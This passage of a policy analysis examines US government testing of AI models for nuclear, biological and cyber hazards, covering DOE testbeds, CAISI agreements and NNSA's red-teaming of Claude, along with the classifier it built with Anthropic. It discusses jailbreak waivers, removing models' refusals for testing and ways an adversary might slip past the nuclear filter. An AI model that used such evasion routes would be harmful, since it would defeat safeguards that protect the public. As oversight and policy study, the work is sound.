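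Argonne already hosts models in this way for scientists. Its research service builds on a 2025 paper about running several models at once "without relying on commercial cloud services", according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). For red-teaming, DOE argues that its testbeds are a "neutral platform" that can hold sensitive data. The neutrality argument is somewhat persuasive, since a company that tests its own model has a stake in the result.

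The testers must also choose between an open and a classified network. On a classified network, they can grade answers against real weapons information, but fewer people can take part. The testers may be unable to tell the developer exactly what its model got right, which makes the problem harder to fix. On an open network, more experts can help and outsiders can repeat the test. As a compromise, testers can ask unclassified questions on an open system and then move the answers to a classified one for grading. This protects the answer key, but not any classified information the model writes on the open system.

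The best computer system for a test depends on the hazard. The case for a classified network is strongest for nuclear weapons. Many questions about biology, chemistry or the power grid do not involve Restricted Data, so testers could often use a system for sensitive but unclassified work. DOE had run such systems before. According to Das, its Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge hosted outside projects whose sensitive data required a secure environment.

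### How much hardware a large model needs

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024, three days before DOE's deadline. At 16-bit precision, a common format for running models, its parameters take up two bytes each, or about 810 gigabytes (GB) of memory in total. Argonne's SambaNova SN30 system had eight accelerators per node, each with one terabyte (TB) of memory, according to ALCF.

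- Arithmetic, memory for the model: 405 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes, or 0.81 TB.
- Arithmetic, memory in one node: 8 accelerators × 1 TB = 8 TB.
- Arithmetic, share of the node: 0.81 TB ÷ 8 TB ≈ 10%.

One of Argonne's eight nodes could therefore hold the whole model with about 7 TB to spare. A model with a trillion parameters would need 2 TB, a quarter of a node's capacity. The U.S. Senate bill on AI at DOE would have automatically counted any model with more than a trillion parameters as "frontier AI".

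Even if a model fits in memory, engineers would still have to make it work with SambaNova's software, and each conversation takes up additional memory. Retraining needs more memory than running the model, because the machine has to store several extra numbers for each parameter while it adjusts them. Argonne's newer Cerebras system, which is meant for training, supports models of up to about 200 billion parameters, according to ALCF's *Cerebras CS-3 and SambaNova SN40L Systems Now Available to Users*. Testers who wanted to remove the refusals from Llama 3.1 405B would need a larger system or a method that adjusts only a small part of the model.

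Argonne had installed the eight SambaNova nodes by April 2023, six months before the order, so DOE had enough memory to test large open-weight models. Good test questions, cleared experts to grade the answers and access to closed models were probably harder to get.

### Privacy-enhancing technologies

DOE also included privacy-enhancing technologies in its account of the testbeds. These tools process large amounts of data without exposing the confidential parts, for example by encrypting data so that a computer can work on it without decrypting it. DOE says its computers suit this research because they can store sensitive data, so researchers can test a technique on both real and artificial records. Its Office of Science and the National Science Foundation launched a network to coordinate research on privacy in AI. DOE also planned to develop and evaluate these technologies with the US AI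 Safety Institute and to help write guidelines for their use.

The research network was a response to section 9(c)(i) of the order, which required the National Science Foundation to fund one in collaboration with the Secretary of Energy. The network does not count towards section 4.1(b), because protecting the records used to train a model does not show whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

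The same technologies could still make hazard testing easier. In principle, a laboratory could use them to test a company's model without showing the company its questions or seeing the model's weights. Computing on encrypted data is usually far slower than ordinary computing, which is a serious obstacle for large models. A more practical method uses chips that hide part of their memory from the machine's owner, though both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer. DOE does not mention hazard testing as a use for these technologies in either of its public descriptions of the work.

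## How the government obtained models to test

A DOE laboratory can use any model that is already available to the public. It needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release, or a version of a closed model that does not refuse dangerous questions. Section 4.1(b) of the order gave DOE no power to compel that consent, so DOE depended on companies' goodwill for some of the models most worth testing.

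### What companies had to report

The order did compel companies to give the government information. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, dual-use foundation models. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence.

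Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights from theft, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, they also had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim list did not include nuclear or chemical weapons.

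The Department of Commerce was to decide which models the rule covered, in consultation with the Secretary of Energy and others. Until it did, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The lower threshold meant the rule could cover small specialised models trained with too little computing to meet the general one.

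By the order's first anniversary, companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. According to CIO Dive, Trump rescinded the reporting requirement on his first day back in office, calling it overly burdensome and harmful to innovation.

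These reports were a poor substitute for access to the models, particularly on nuclear weapons, where companies could not fully grade the answers. The order called for the reports to go to "the Federal Government", so Commerce could share them with DOE but did not have to.

### Voluntary agreements

Some developers worked with DOE directly. Anthropic let NNSA test Claude, and OpenAI worked with Los Alamos on biological risks. The full terms of these arrangements do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether either company promised DOE access to its later models.

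AISI, the Commerce Department's safety institute, made broader agreements with the same two companies. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the announcement to August 2024, a month after DOE's deadline. AISI would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. By the end of October, it had completed pre-release testing of one new advanced model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

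NIST (2026) gave more detail about such agreements in a presentation that March. The developer gives the institute privileged access to its models, and the two sides share results confidentially so that the developer can improve its safeguards. The developer also waives its terms of service so that testers can "jailbreak" the model, or get past its refusals. Without a waiver, a tester who does this through an ordinary account risks breaking the contract and losing access.

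### The TRAINS Taskforce

AISI had the agreements, but much of the government's knowledge about weapons was in other agencies. On 20 November 2024 it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with itself as chair. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the initial members:

- DOE and ten of its laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River
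- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA)
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the National Institutes of Health

The ten laboratories include Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the three that design nuclear weapons for NNSA. Taskforce members were to jointly develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks and conduct risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Their subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. These cover most of the list in section 4.1(b) and add radiological hazards. However, AISI announced the taskforce almost four months after DOE's deadline and presented it as a response to the National Security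 Memorandum of October 2024, so it is weak evidence that DOE had carried out section 4.1(b).

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent two people to the taskforce: Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja said the taskforce would let safety experts evaluate models before deployment, but the laboratory's announcement mentions no completed tests.

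TRAINS was still active in May 2026. NIST says in an updated copy of its launch announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, that the taskforce has continued to expand and includes participants from more than ten agencies. NIST's March presentation named only the original members, including DOE, so the taskforce may have grown that spring or NIST may have counted differently. NIST does not say how often the taskforce meets.

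A web search for the taskforce by name finds no published report, benchmark or test result. This may be intentional, because one goal NIST lists is to distribute findings to "key partners" in the government's national security community. Neither NIST nor DOE identifies a joint test in these accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ten laboratories have done.

### From AISI to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established AISI as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that he described this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", but describes the centre's core work as largely unchanged.

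CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements were continuing in updated form (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI therefore had agreements with five companies, and Meta was not one of them.

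DOE can take part in this testing, but the announcement does not give it a right to do so. Evaluators from across government "may participate", and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which NNSA staff would need. In its March presentation, NIST said CAISI assessed models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and coordinated with other agencies. It did not mention nuclear capabilities, perhaps because NNSA handles those, though NIST does not say this.

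CAISI's position is insecure. Tom's Hardware notes that it has no permanent basis in law, and Commerce later removed the announcement of the May agreements from its website without explanation. In June, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The halt to publication matters less for nuclear results, which might be secret anyway, than for biology and chemistry, where CAISI could have published more.

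Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing its research. In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned businesses about unsafe models.

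### The order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration moved towards a more formal system because of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to develop, in consultation with NIST and others, a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

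Participation is voluntary. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, for example to give operators of critical infrastructure time to strengthen their defences. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order would also allow a much shorter review. It expressly rules out using this section of the order to create a mandatory licence.

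The order does not name DOE or NNSA, which could help design the system only under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate". The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could explain how to build a nuclear weapon would not qualify. Brianna Rosen of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argues that the decision should also consider other dangerous capabilities. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued days later, does give the Secretary of Energy a role in working with industry on AI security, which could include joint testing.

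DOE could still obtain models through its own arrangements with developers or by taking part in CAISI's evaluations. But neither the May agreements, as NIST describes them, nor the June order entitles DOE or NNSA to receive a model.

An official said the government had completed the framework by its deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It had still not released the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders are no more able to check this claim of completion than the July 2024 claim that DOE's testbeds were complete.

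Some secrecy is defensible, because a published cyber benchmark could reveal which attacks the government can carry out or fears most. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes a similar argument but concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres that already hold Defense Department contracts, which would keep the tests secret while letting someone else look for errors. Its examples include no DOE laboratories.

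### Before or after release

If testers find a problem before release, the developer can fix it before anyone exploits it. Timing is critical for open-weight models because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

Developers object mainly to delay. A draft of the June order allowed up to 90 days for review, but technology executives and some of Trump's advisers said this was too long, according to CIO Dive. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives argued it would slow product releases. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may instead be too short to identify the risks. This is a particular concern for nuclear tests, since getting a model onto a secret network could use up much of the time.

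Testing after release does not delay a launch, and it can cover later updates and the tools that customers connect to the model. CAISI's agreements allow testing both before and after release, which is better than choosing one, provided that the government has enough testers. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that it did, telling CNN that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the big companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). The UK's equivalent has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. DOE's laboratories could make up part of the shortfall, but their experts have other work.

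### With or without safeguards

Section 4.1(b) required DOE to measure dangerous capabilities and develop guardrails, which gave it reasons to test a model both with and without safeguards. A model that gives dangerous answers without safeguards may be reasonably safe as sold, but the test result still matters because users find jailbreaks and thieves may steal the weights.

Developers seem to accept this argument, at least when dealing with CAISI. NIST says they "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that the company tests its own models but that CAISI adds technical, scientific and national security expertise. On nuclear weapons, DOE can make a stronger case than CAISI that it offers such expertise.

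Sharing a model for testing risks giving more people access to a dangerous version of it. The June order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks and intellectual property, but the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also says participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Developers therefore have security and commercial reasons to limit what they share.

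### Voluntary or compelled

Industry groups prefer a voluntary system. Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance praised the June order for its "voluntary and phased approach", and Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council said that the United States leads through voluntary frameworks rather than regulation. A voluntary system may also work better in practice, because testers need engineers to explain a model, repair its connections and supply a version that does not refuse requests. A reluctant company can obey an order without giving much of this help.

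The weakness of voluntary access is that companies can decline, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expects voluntary information-sharing to prove insufficient as companies have more to lose from transparency. So far the leading developers have mostly cooperated. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while it was fighting the Pentagon in court over the department's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. This cooperation is encouraging, but it does not show what a company would do if a test threatened to delay its most valuable product.

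The word "voluntary" can also understate the pressure on companies. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the June order voluntary in form but stresses how much it sets up, including the classified benchmarks and the review before release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this may find it hard to refuse an invitation.

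The mandatory reports under section 4.2(a) ended when Trump revoked the order, but the voluntary agreements of August 2024 survived the change of president in revised form. A law would be harder to undo than an executive order. H.R. 6356, a bill introduced in 2025, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, but it was still a proposal when the Congressional Research Service described it in July 2026.

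## Testing for nuclear and radiological hazards, and the filter that followed

The clearest public case of DOE testing a commercial model for one of the order's hazards is NNSA's work on Anthropic's Claude. It began in April 2024, three months before DOE's deadline, and led to a filter that Anthropic was running on some user conversations by August 2025. Most public information about the work comes from Anthropic.

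### Why a company cannot run the test alone

A company cannot lawfully check its model's answers against Restricted Data. Physicists without a security clearance can compare the answers with the open literature to see whether the model is repeating public knowledge, but the worrying answers are those that go beyond that literature.

Writing the questions is difficult for a similar reason. A good question targets a point where weapon-makers get stuck, and knowing where they get stuck is itself weapons knowledge. Even without the answers, a list of fifty such questions could help a country starting a weapons programme, so NNSA cannot simply send its test to a company.

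A company could also get into legal trouble if its test elicited nuclear weapons information. Under a doctrine known as "born secret", information about nuclear weapons design can count as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. CITP Blog's *AI "Born Secret"?*, from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. By the same logic, a company that got a correct design from its model could have no right to keep or share the transcript. A court might reject such a broad reading of the law, but few companies would want to litigate the question.

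These obstacles may have discouraged research. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, observes that AI researchers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones. It suggests the reason may be that progress seems difficult without nuclear expertise and access to classified information.

The argument from secrecy is weaker for radiological hazards. A device that scatters radioactive material does not need a nuclear weapon design, so a company could test whether a model helps with such a device using largely unclassified information. Some details would still be unavailable, such as how particular sites guard their radioactive sources. Anthropic nevertheless said in February 2026 that it ran no internal evaluations for nuclear or radiological risk and relied on NNSA for both.

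### The red-teaming of Claude

NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, two months into what Anthropic calls a formal partnership. They worked in a Top Secret environment, using a version of Claude that Anthropic had prepared for government use through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. They wanted to know whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as developing weapons. Another, wider aim, according to Anthropic, was to learn how language models might help address nuclear risks as well as contribute to them.

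The public learned of this seven months later, in November 2024, from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. By then NNSA had access to a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the pilot was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. That is hard to verify because the existence of another company's classified test might be secret.

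Fu's testimony suggests that NNSA's wider work with industry began before the order, but the tests of Claude began about six months after Biden signed it. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios about the need to test AI's ability "to generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". Her words closely follow section 4.1(b), so NNSA probably saw the tests as part of the work required by that section. The tests are also the most likely basis for the White House's claim in October 2024 that DOE had already tested models for risks to nuclear security.

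Anthropic did not publish the findings, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public accounts omit the number of testers and questions, whether NNSA used a version of Claude without safeguards, and whether the model was more helpful than a search engine. NNSA later helped to build a filter, which suggests that it thought some nuclear conversations were worth monitoring, but does not show that Claude had revealed a secret.

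The testing continued after the pilot. Anthropic said in August 2025 that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations. In February 2026 it described the partnership in the present tense in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and safety published with the model. Anthropic does not say there whether NNSA had tested Opus 4.6, and it has named only the two Sonnet models as test subjects.

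### A standing capability

President Biden gave DOE much more detailed instructions on 24 October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. The memorandum put the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models for most hazards but reserved nuclear risk for DOE. Within 120 days, DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, was to "seek to develop" the capability to test models rapidly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. Section 4.1(b) had not covered radiological hazards, so the memorandum added them.

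The table compares the main requirements with the public evidence. The dates are calculated from the day Biden issued the memorandum.

| Requirement | Due | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, including tests with Restricted Data | 21 February 2025 | A Top Secret environment was in use from April 2024. The use of Restricted Data is unconfirmed. |
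| Automated evaluations, regularly updated | 21 February 2025 | No direct evidence. NNSA gives Anthropic "high-level metrics", which could come from automated or human testing. |
| An interface for human red-teamers | 21 February 2025 | NNSA staff red-teamed Claude, so they had some way of using it. |
| Technical and legal means of transferring government, open-weight and proprietary models quickly and securely | 21 February 2025 | NNSA received at least two Anthropic models. |
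| Initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA receiving it | 22 April 2025 | None |
| Assessment for the President, repeated at least once a year | 21 July 2025 | None |

Automated and human tests find different things. Once the questions and grading rules exist, a computer can quickly run thousands of questions on a new model and compare its scores with those of earlier models. Human experts can follow up on a partly useful answer, rephrase a question the model refused, or notice a kind of help the automated test doesn't cover. The memorandum also called for tests on models as supplied and, where appropriate, on models that NNSA had retrained to perform better.

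The 30-day limit began only when NNSA received a model "at an appropriate classification level", so time spent getting the model onto a secret network did not count. A model could therefore have been on public sale for months before NNSA missed the deadline.

The annual assessment would have addressed a weakness of section 4.1(b), which required no report from DOE. For the assessment, DOE had to summarise the findings on each model tested in the previous year, state whether anything needed correcting, and judge whether the testing methods were adequate. DOE also had to share its results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days of finishing an evaluation, subject to the rules on classified information. But none of this had to be public, and DOE would have been judging its own methods.

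Biden left office before any of these deadlines arrived. The memorandum stayed in force until June 2026, so the change of president did not cancel the duties. The day after Biden issued it, DOE announced that NNSA would lead the testing (Department of Energy, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, 2024). An undated DOE web page, *AI*, describes NNSA in the present tense as leading the same work. The page carries a blog date of June 2025, so DOE apparently still had it online under Trump. However, its wording is very close to that of the October 2024 announcement, and DOE may have reused the text, so the page is weak evidence that NNSA built anything new.

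In June 2026, NNSA launched a cloud system with AWS for data classified as Secret/Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). A spokesperson called it the first cloud environment with "enterprise authorization" to process such data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. NNSA linked the system to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for using AI in scientific discovery, and did not present it as a place to test models for hazards.

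Restricted Data has its own rules, so a Top Secret cloud is not automatically approved to hold it. The testers in 2024 may have had a narrower approval for their project, or they may have kept Restricted Data out of their questions and graded the answers elsewhere. Even then, if the model produced accurate weapons information, they would have needed a lawful way to store it.

### How NNSA and Anthropic built the filter

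After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to develop a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts emails. That timing puts the start of development at around April 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. The classifier grew out of work done under section 4.1(b) but was not part of what DOE had ready by July 2024.

NNSA started by compiling a list of risk indicators based on its red-teaming, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing nuclear weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic. This let NNSA pass on some of the practical value of its knowledge without revealing the knowledge itself. But it presumably had to leave out any indicator that would have revealed a secret, and the most specific indicators might have been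 the most useful.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations in real time. To test it, Anthropic needed examples of both dangerous and harmless conversations. NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to share its users' chats, so Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

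Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA, which checked whether they matched the expected label for each prompt, harmful or benign. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the process. NNSA also supplied the list, while Anthropic built the software.

Anthropic was already using the classifier to monitor an undisclosed percentage of Claude traffic when it announced the tool in August 2025. It called the classifier an experimental addition to its safeguards and did not say that the classifier blocks Claude's answers. A filter that only labels conversations reduces the risk if someone acts on the labels, for example by closing a user's account, and that may happen after the user has received an answer.

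### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic reported three results from the test with artificial prompts:

- The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and so missed 5.2%.
- It wrongly flagged none of the benign prompts.
- It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

The classifier's false positives are easy to confuse with its false negatives. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first gave 5.2% as the share of benign conversations that the classifier flagged, and Axios later published a correction.

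The 96% accuracy figure depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts, which Anthropic did not publish but which can be calculated. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal the 5.2% miss rate multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful. That share is therefore about 73%. In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

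Eighty-one benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3.6% would still make no errors on 81 benign prompts about one time in twenty, so the absence of false alarms in this test is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any rate from zero to about 3.6%. The test was too small to support Anthropic's statement that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions".

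Even this calculation assumes that the artificial prompts resembled real conversations, which Anthropic later found to be more complex. If Anthropic measured the classifier's final performance on the same prompts that had guided its repeated adjustments, the figures would also be somewhat too favorable. Anthropic does not say whether it kept a separate set for the final test.

### Why most alarms could be false

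Very few people ask a chatbot for help building a nuclear weapon, so the filter's false-alarm rate is crucial. If it wrongly flags even a small percentage of harmless conversations, false alarms can far outnumber all the harmful conversations.

Anthropic has not published how many conversations are truly concerning. At a hypothetical rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be 100 in 10 million conversations. With a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier would catch about 95 of them and miss about 5. The number of false alarms would depend on how often it flags the other 9,999,900.

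| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Concerning conversations caught | Share of flags that are truly concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

The last column is calculated as *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *d* is the detection rate, *b* is the share of conversations that are truly concerning, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Improving detection has little effect on the result. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a classifier that caught all 100 concerning conversations would raise the share from 0.9% to only 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would raise it to 9%.

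Overall accuracy is almost useless here. A program that never flagged anything would label 99.999% of these conversations correctly and catch nobody.

The table may make the classifier's task look harder than it is. Most people talk to Claude about subjects such as software or recipes, and a nuclear classifier should almost never flag those conversations. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear subjects, and that all the false alarms come from that group. There would be 10,000 nuclear conversations, 9,900 of them harmless. Even at the 3.6% rate that Anthropic's test could not rule out, the classifier would raise about 356 false alarms alongside its 95 correct ones, so about one flag in five would be correct. If there were 10 concerning conversations instead of 100, about one flag in 39 would be correct.

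A small team could review a few hundred flags, so a classifier can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. A wrongly flagged student loses little if a reviewer closes the case, but would lose much more if Anthropic suspended flagged accounts automatically or reported them to the government.

### What happened with real users

Anthropic said that the classifier performed well on real conversations but published no detection or false-alarm rate for them. It acknowledged that when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic then used a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that they were harmless.

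This episode shows a limit of the artificial test. News can suddenly increase the number of innocent conversations that mention enrichment or warheads, and a fixed set of prompts written beforehand is unlikely to include similar ones. A second check is a sensible remedy, but it could wrongly clear a harmful conversation that the classifier had caught, and Anthropic gave no figures for such errors.

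In one example Anthropic reported, the classifier correctly flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Because they were not trying to trigger or evade the filter, this was a fairer test than a staged demonstration. But their prompts were deliberately concerning, which may have made them easier to spot than a careful adversary's questions. Someone who knew about the filter might spread a request over several accounts or disguise it as coursework. Anthropic did not mention any real attempt to develop a weapon in its announcement.

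Conversations the filter misses are harder to count than false alarms, because nobody reviews a conversation that wasn't flagged. Anthropic could estimate the number of misses by having experts read a random sample of unflagged nuclear conversations, but if misses are very rare, the sample would need to be large to include even one.

### How much a chatbot could add

Some experts doubt that a lack of knowledge is what stops people from building nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and VCDNP held workshops with nuclear-security specialists in 2025. The forum's *Research Update* (2026) concludes that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, not "hazardous nuclear knowledge". It suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may deserve more attention than testing AI models.

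Phillips's paper design supports this view. If an undergraduate could produce it from public sources in 1976, a chatbot that explains the same physics today may add little. Turning a paper design into a working weapon also takes much more work and requires plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply.

The conclusion is persuasive about terrorists and other small groups, but less so about governments. A state that can already produce nuclear material may still face years of engineering work, and a model that helped it avoid mistakes could save time. The forum's workshops focused on the security of civilian materials and facilities and deliberately avoided weapons development, partly because of the secrecy around it, so they could not establish how much AI would help a state. NNSA is in a better position to answer that question, but any answer it has reached is not public. The forum also represents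 companies that would benefit from the view that the most important safeguards are at nuclear plants.

Even for small groups, a model might help with getting material or attacking a plant. The workshop participants identified three abilities that could become a concern:

- combining scattered public information to find weaknesses in a facility
- planning an attack and simulating different versions of it
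- deceiving staff with convincing false messages

Much of the threat of nuclear material theft resembles the threat to other infrastructure. A person planning a theft might ask about guard rotas, lorry routes or a brand of alarm without ever mentioning a weapon. Anthropic's classifier screens for signs of nuclear weapons development, so it might miss such a conversation. If getting material is the main obstacle to building a weapon, the classifier may be screening for the less important kind of help.

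That is a reason to keep the classifier and add other safeguards. It was probably cheap to build compared with physical security at a nuclear site, and a successful nuclear attack would be so destructive that even a small reduction in its likelihood could justify the cost. The case for it would be stronger if NNSA or Anthropic had published an estimate of how much Claude helps a would-be weapon-maker.

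### Should the results stay secret?

NNSA has good reason to withhold detailed results. Someone who asks a chatbot about weapons design currently cannot easily tell a correct answer from an invented one. If NNSA announced that a model had answered nine out of ten questions on some topic correctly, anyone could ask it about that topic with more confidence in the reply. A weapon-maker could also use a ranking of models by nuclear knowledge to choose which one to use.

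Secrecy also limits what the developer learns. NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so Anthropic may know that its model did badly without knowing which answers caused the problem. In February 2026 the company judged that its models could not yet substantially help a state with moderate resources to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It supported the biological part of this judgement with pages of test results, including scores and thresholds. For nuclear and radiological weapons it published one paragraph, in which it described the partnership and said that the results were not public, so outsiders cannot check the evidence for that part of the judgement.

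This trust is harder to give because both partners benefit from reporting a success. Anthropic can present itself as a responsible company, and NNSA can show that it is keeping up with a new technology. Neither gains much by publicising a weak test or a model that did badly.

NNSA could release more without revealing weapons information. It could name the models it had tested and the dates, say whether it had removed their safeguards, and describe how it compared them with ordinary search tools. After a developer had fixed a problem, NNSA could report that too. These disclosures would show whether NNSA was keeping up with new models, though they would not prove that the tests were good.

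People with clearances could check the rest. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that independent research centres review the NSA's secret cyber tests, and the same arrangement could work for NNSA. The reviewers would need access to Restricted Data and enough independence from the laboratories that wrote the tests. Congress or DOE's Inspector General could also examine the tests, though neither appears to have published such a review.

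The Frontier Model Forum wants to develop shared tests that use no classified information. Outsiders could repeat these tests, and companies could run them without waiting for NNSA. They would suit questions about planning a theft or deceiving staff, though the forum warns that secrecy about security arrangements makes it hard for companies to design realistic tests. Unclassified tests could not show whether a model had worked out a real weapons secret.

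### Other developers and testing in 2026

Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which it helped found and whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No public evidence shows that any of them did. The forum's research update, published five months after Anthropic's announcement, mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard but names no company that had adopted Anthropic's. The forum's page *AI-Nuclear Workstream* still describes a shared understanding of safeguards as an aim.

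Companies do not always announce their security measures, so others may be using something similar. Besides the software, they would need people to review flagged conversations and NNSA's agreement to any wider use of its indicators. The method is of little use for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filter.

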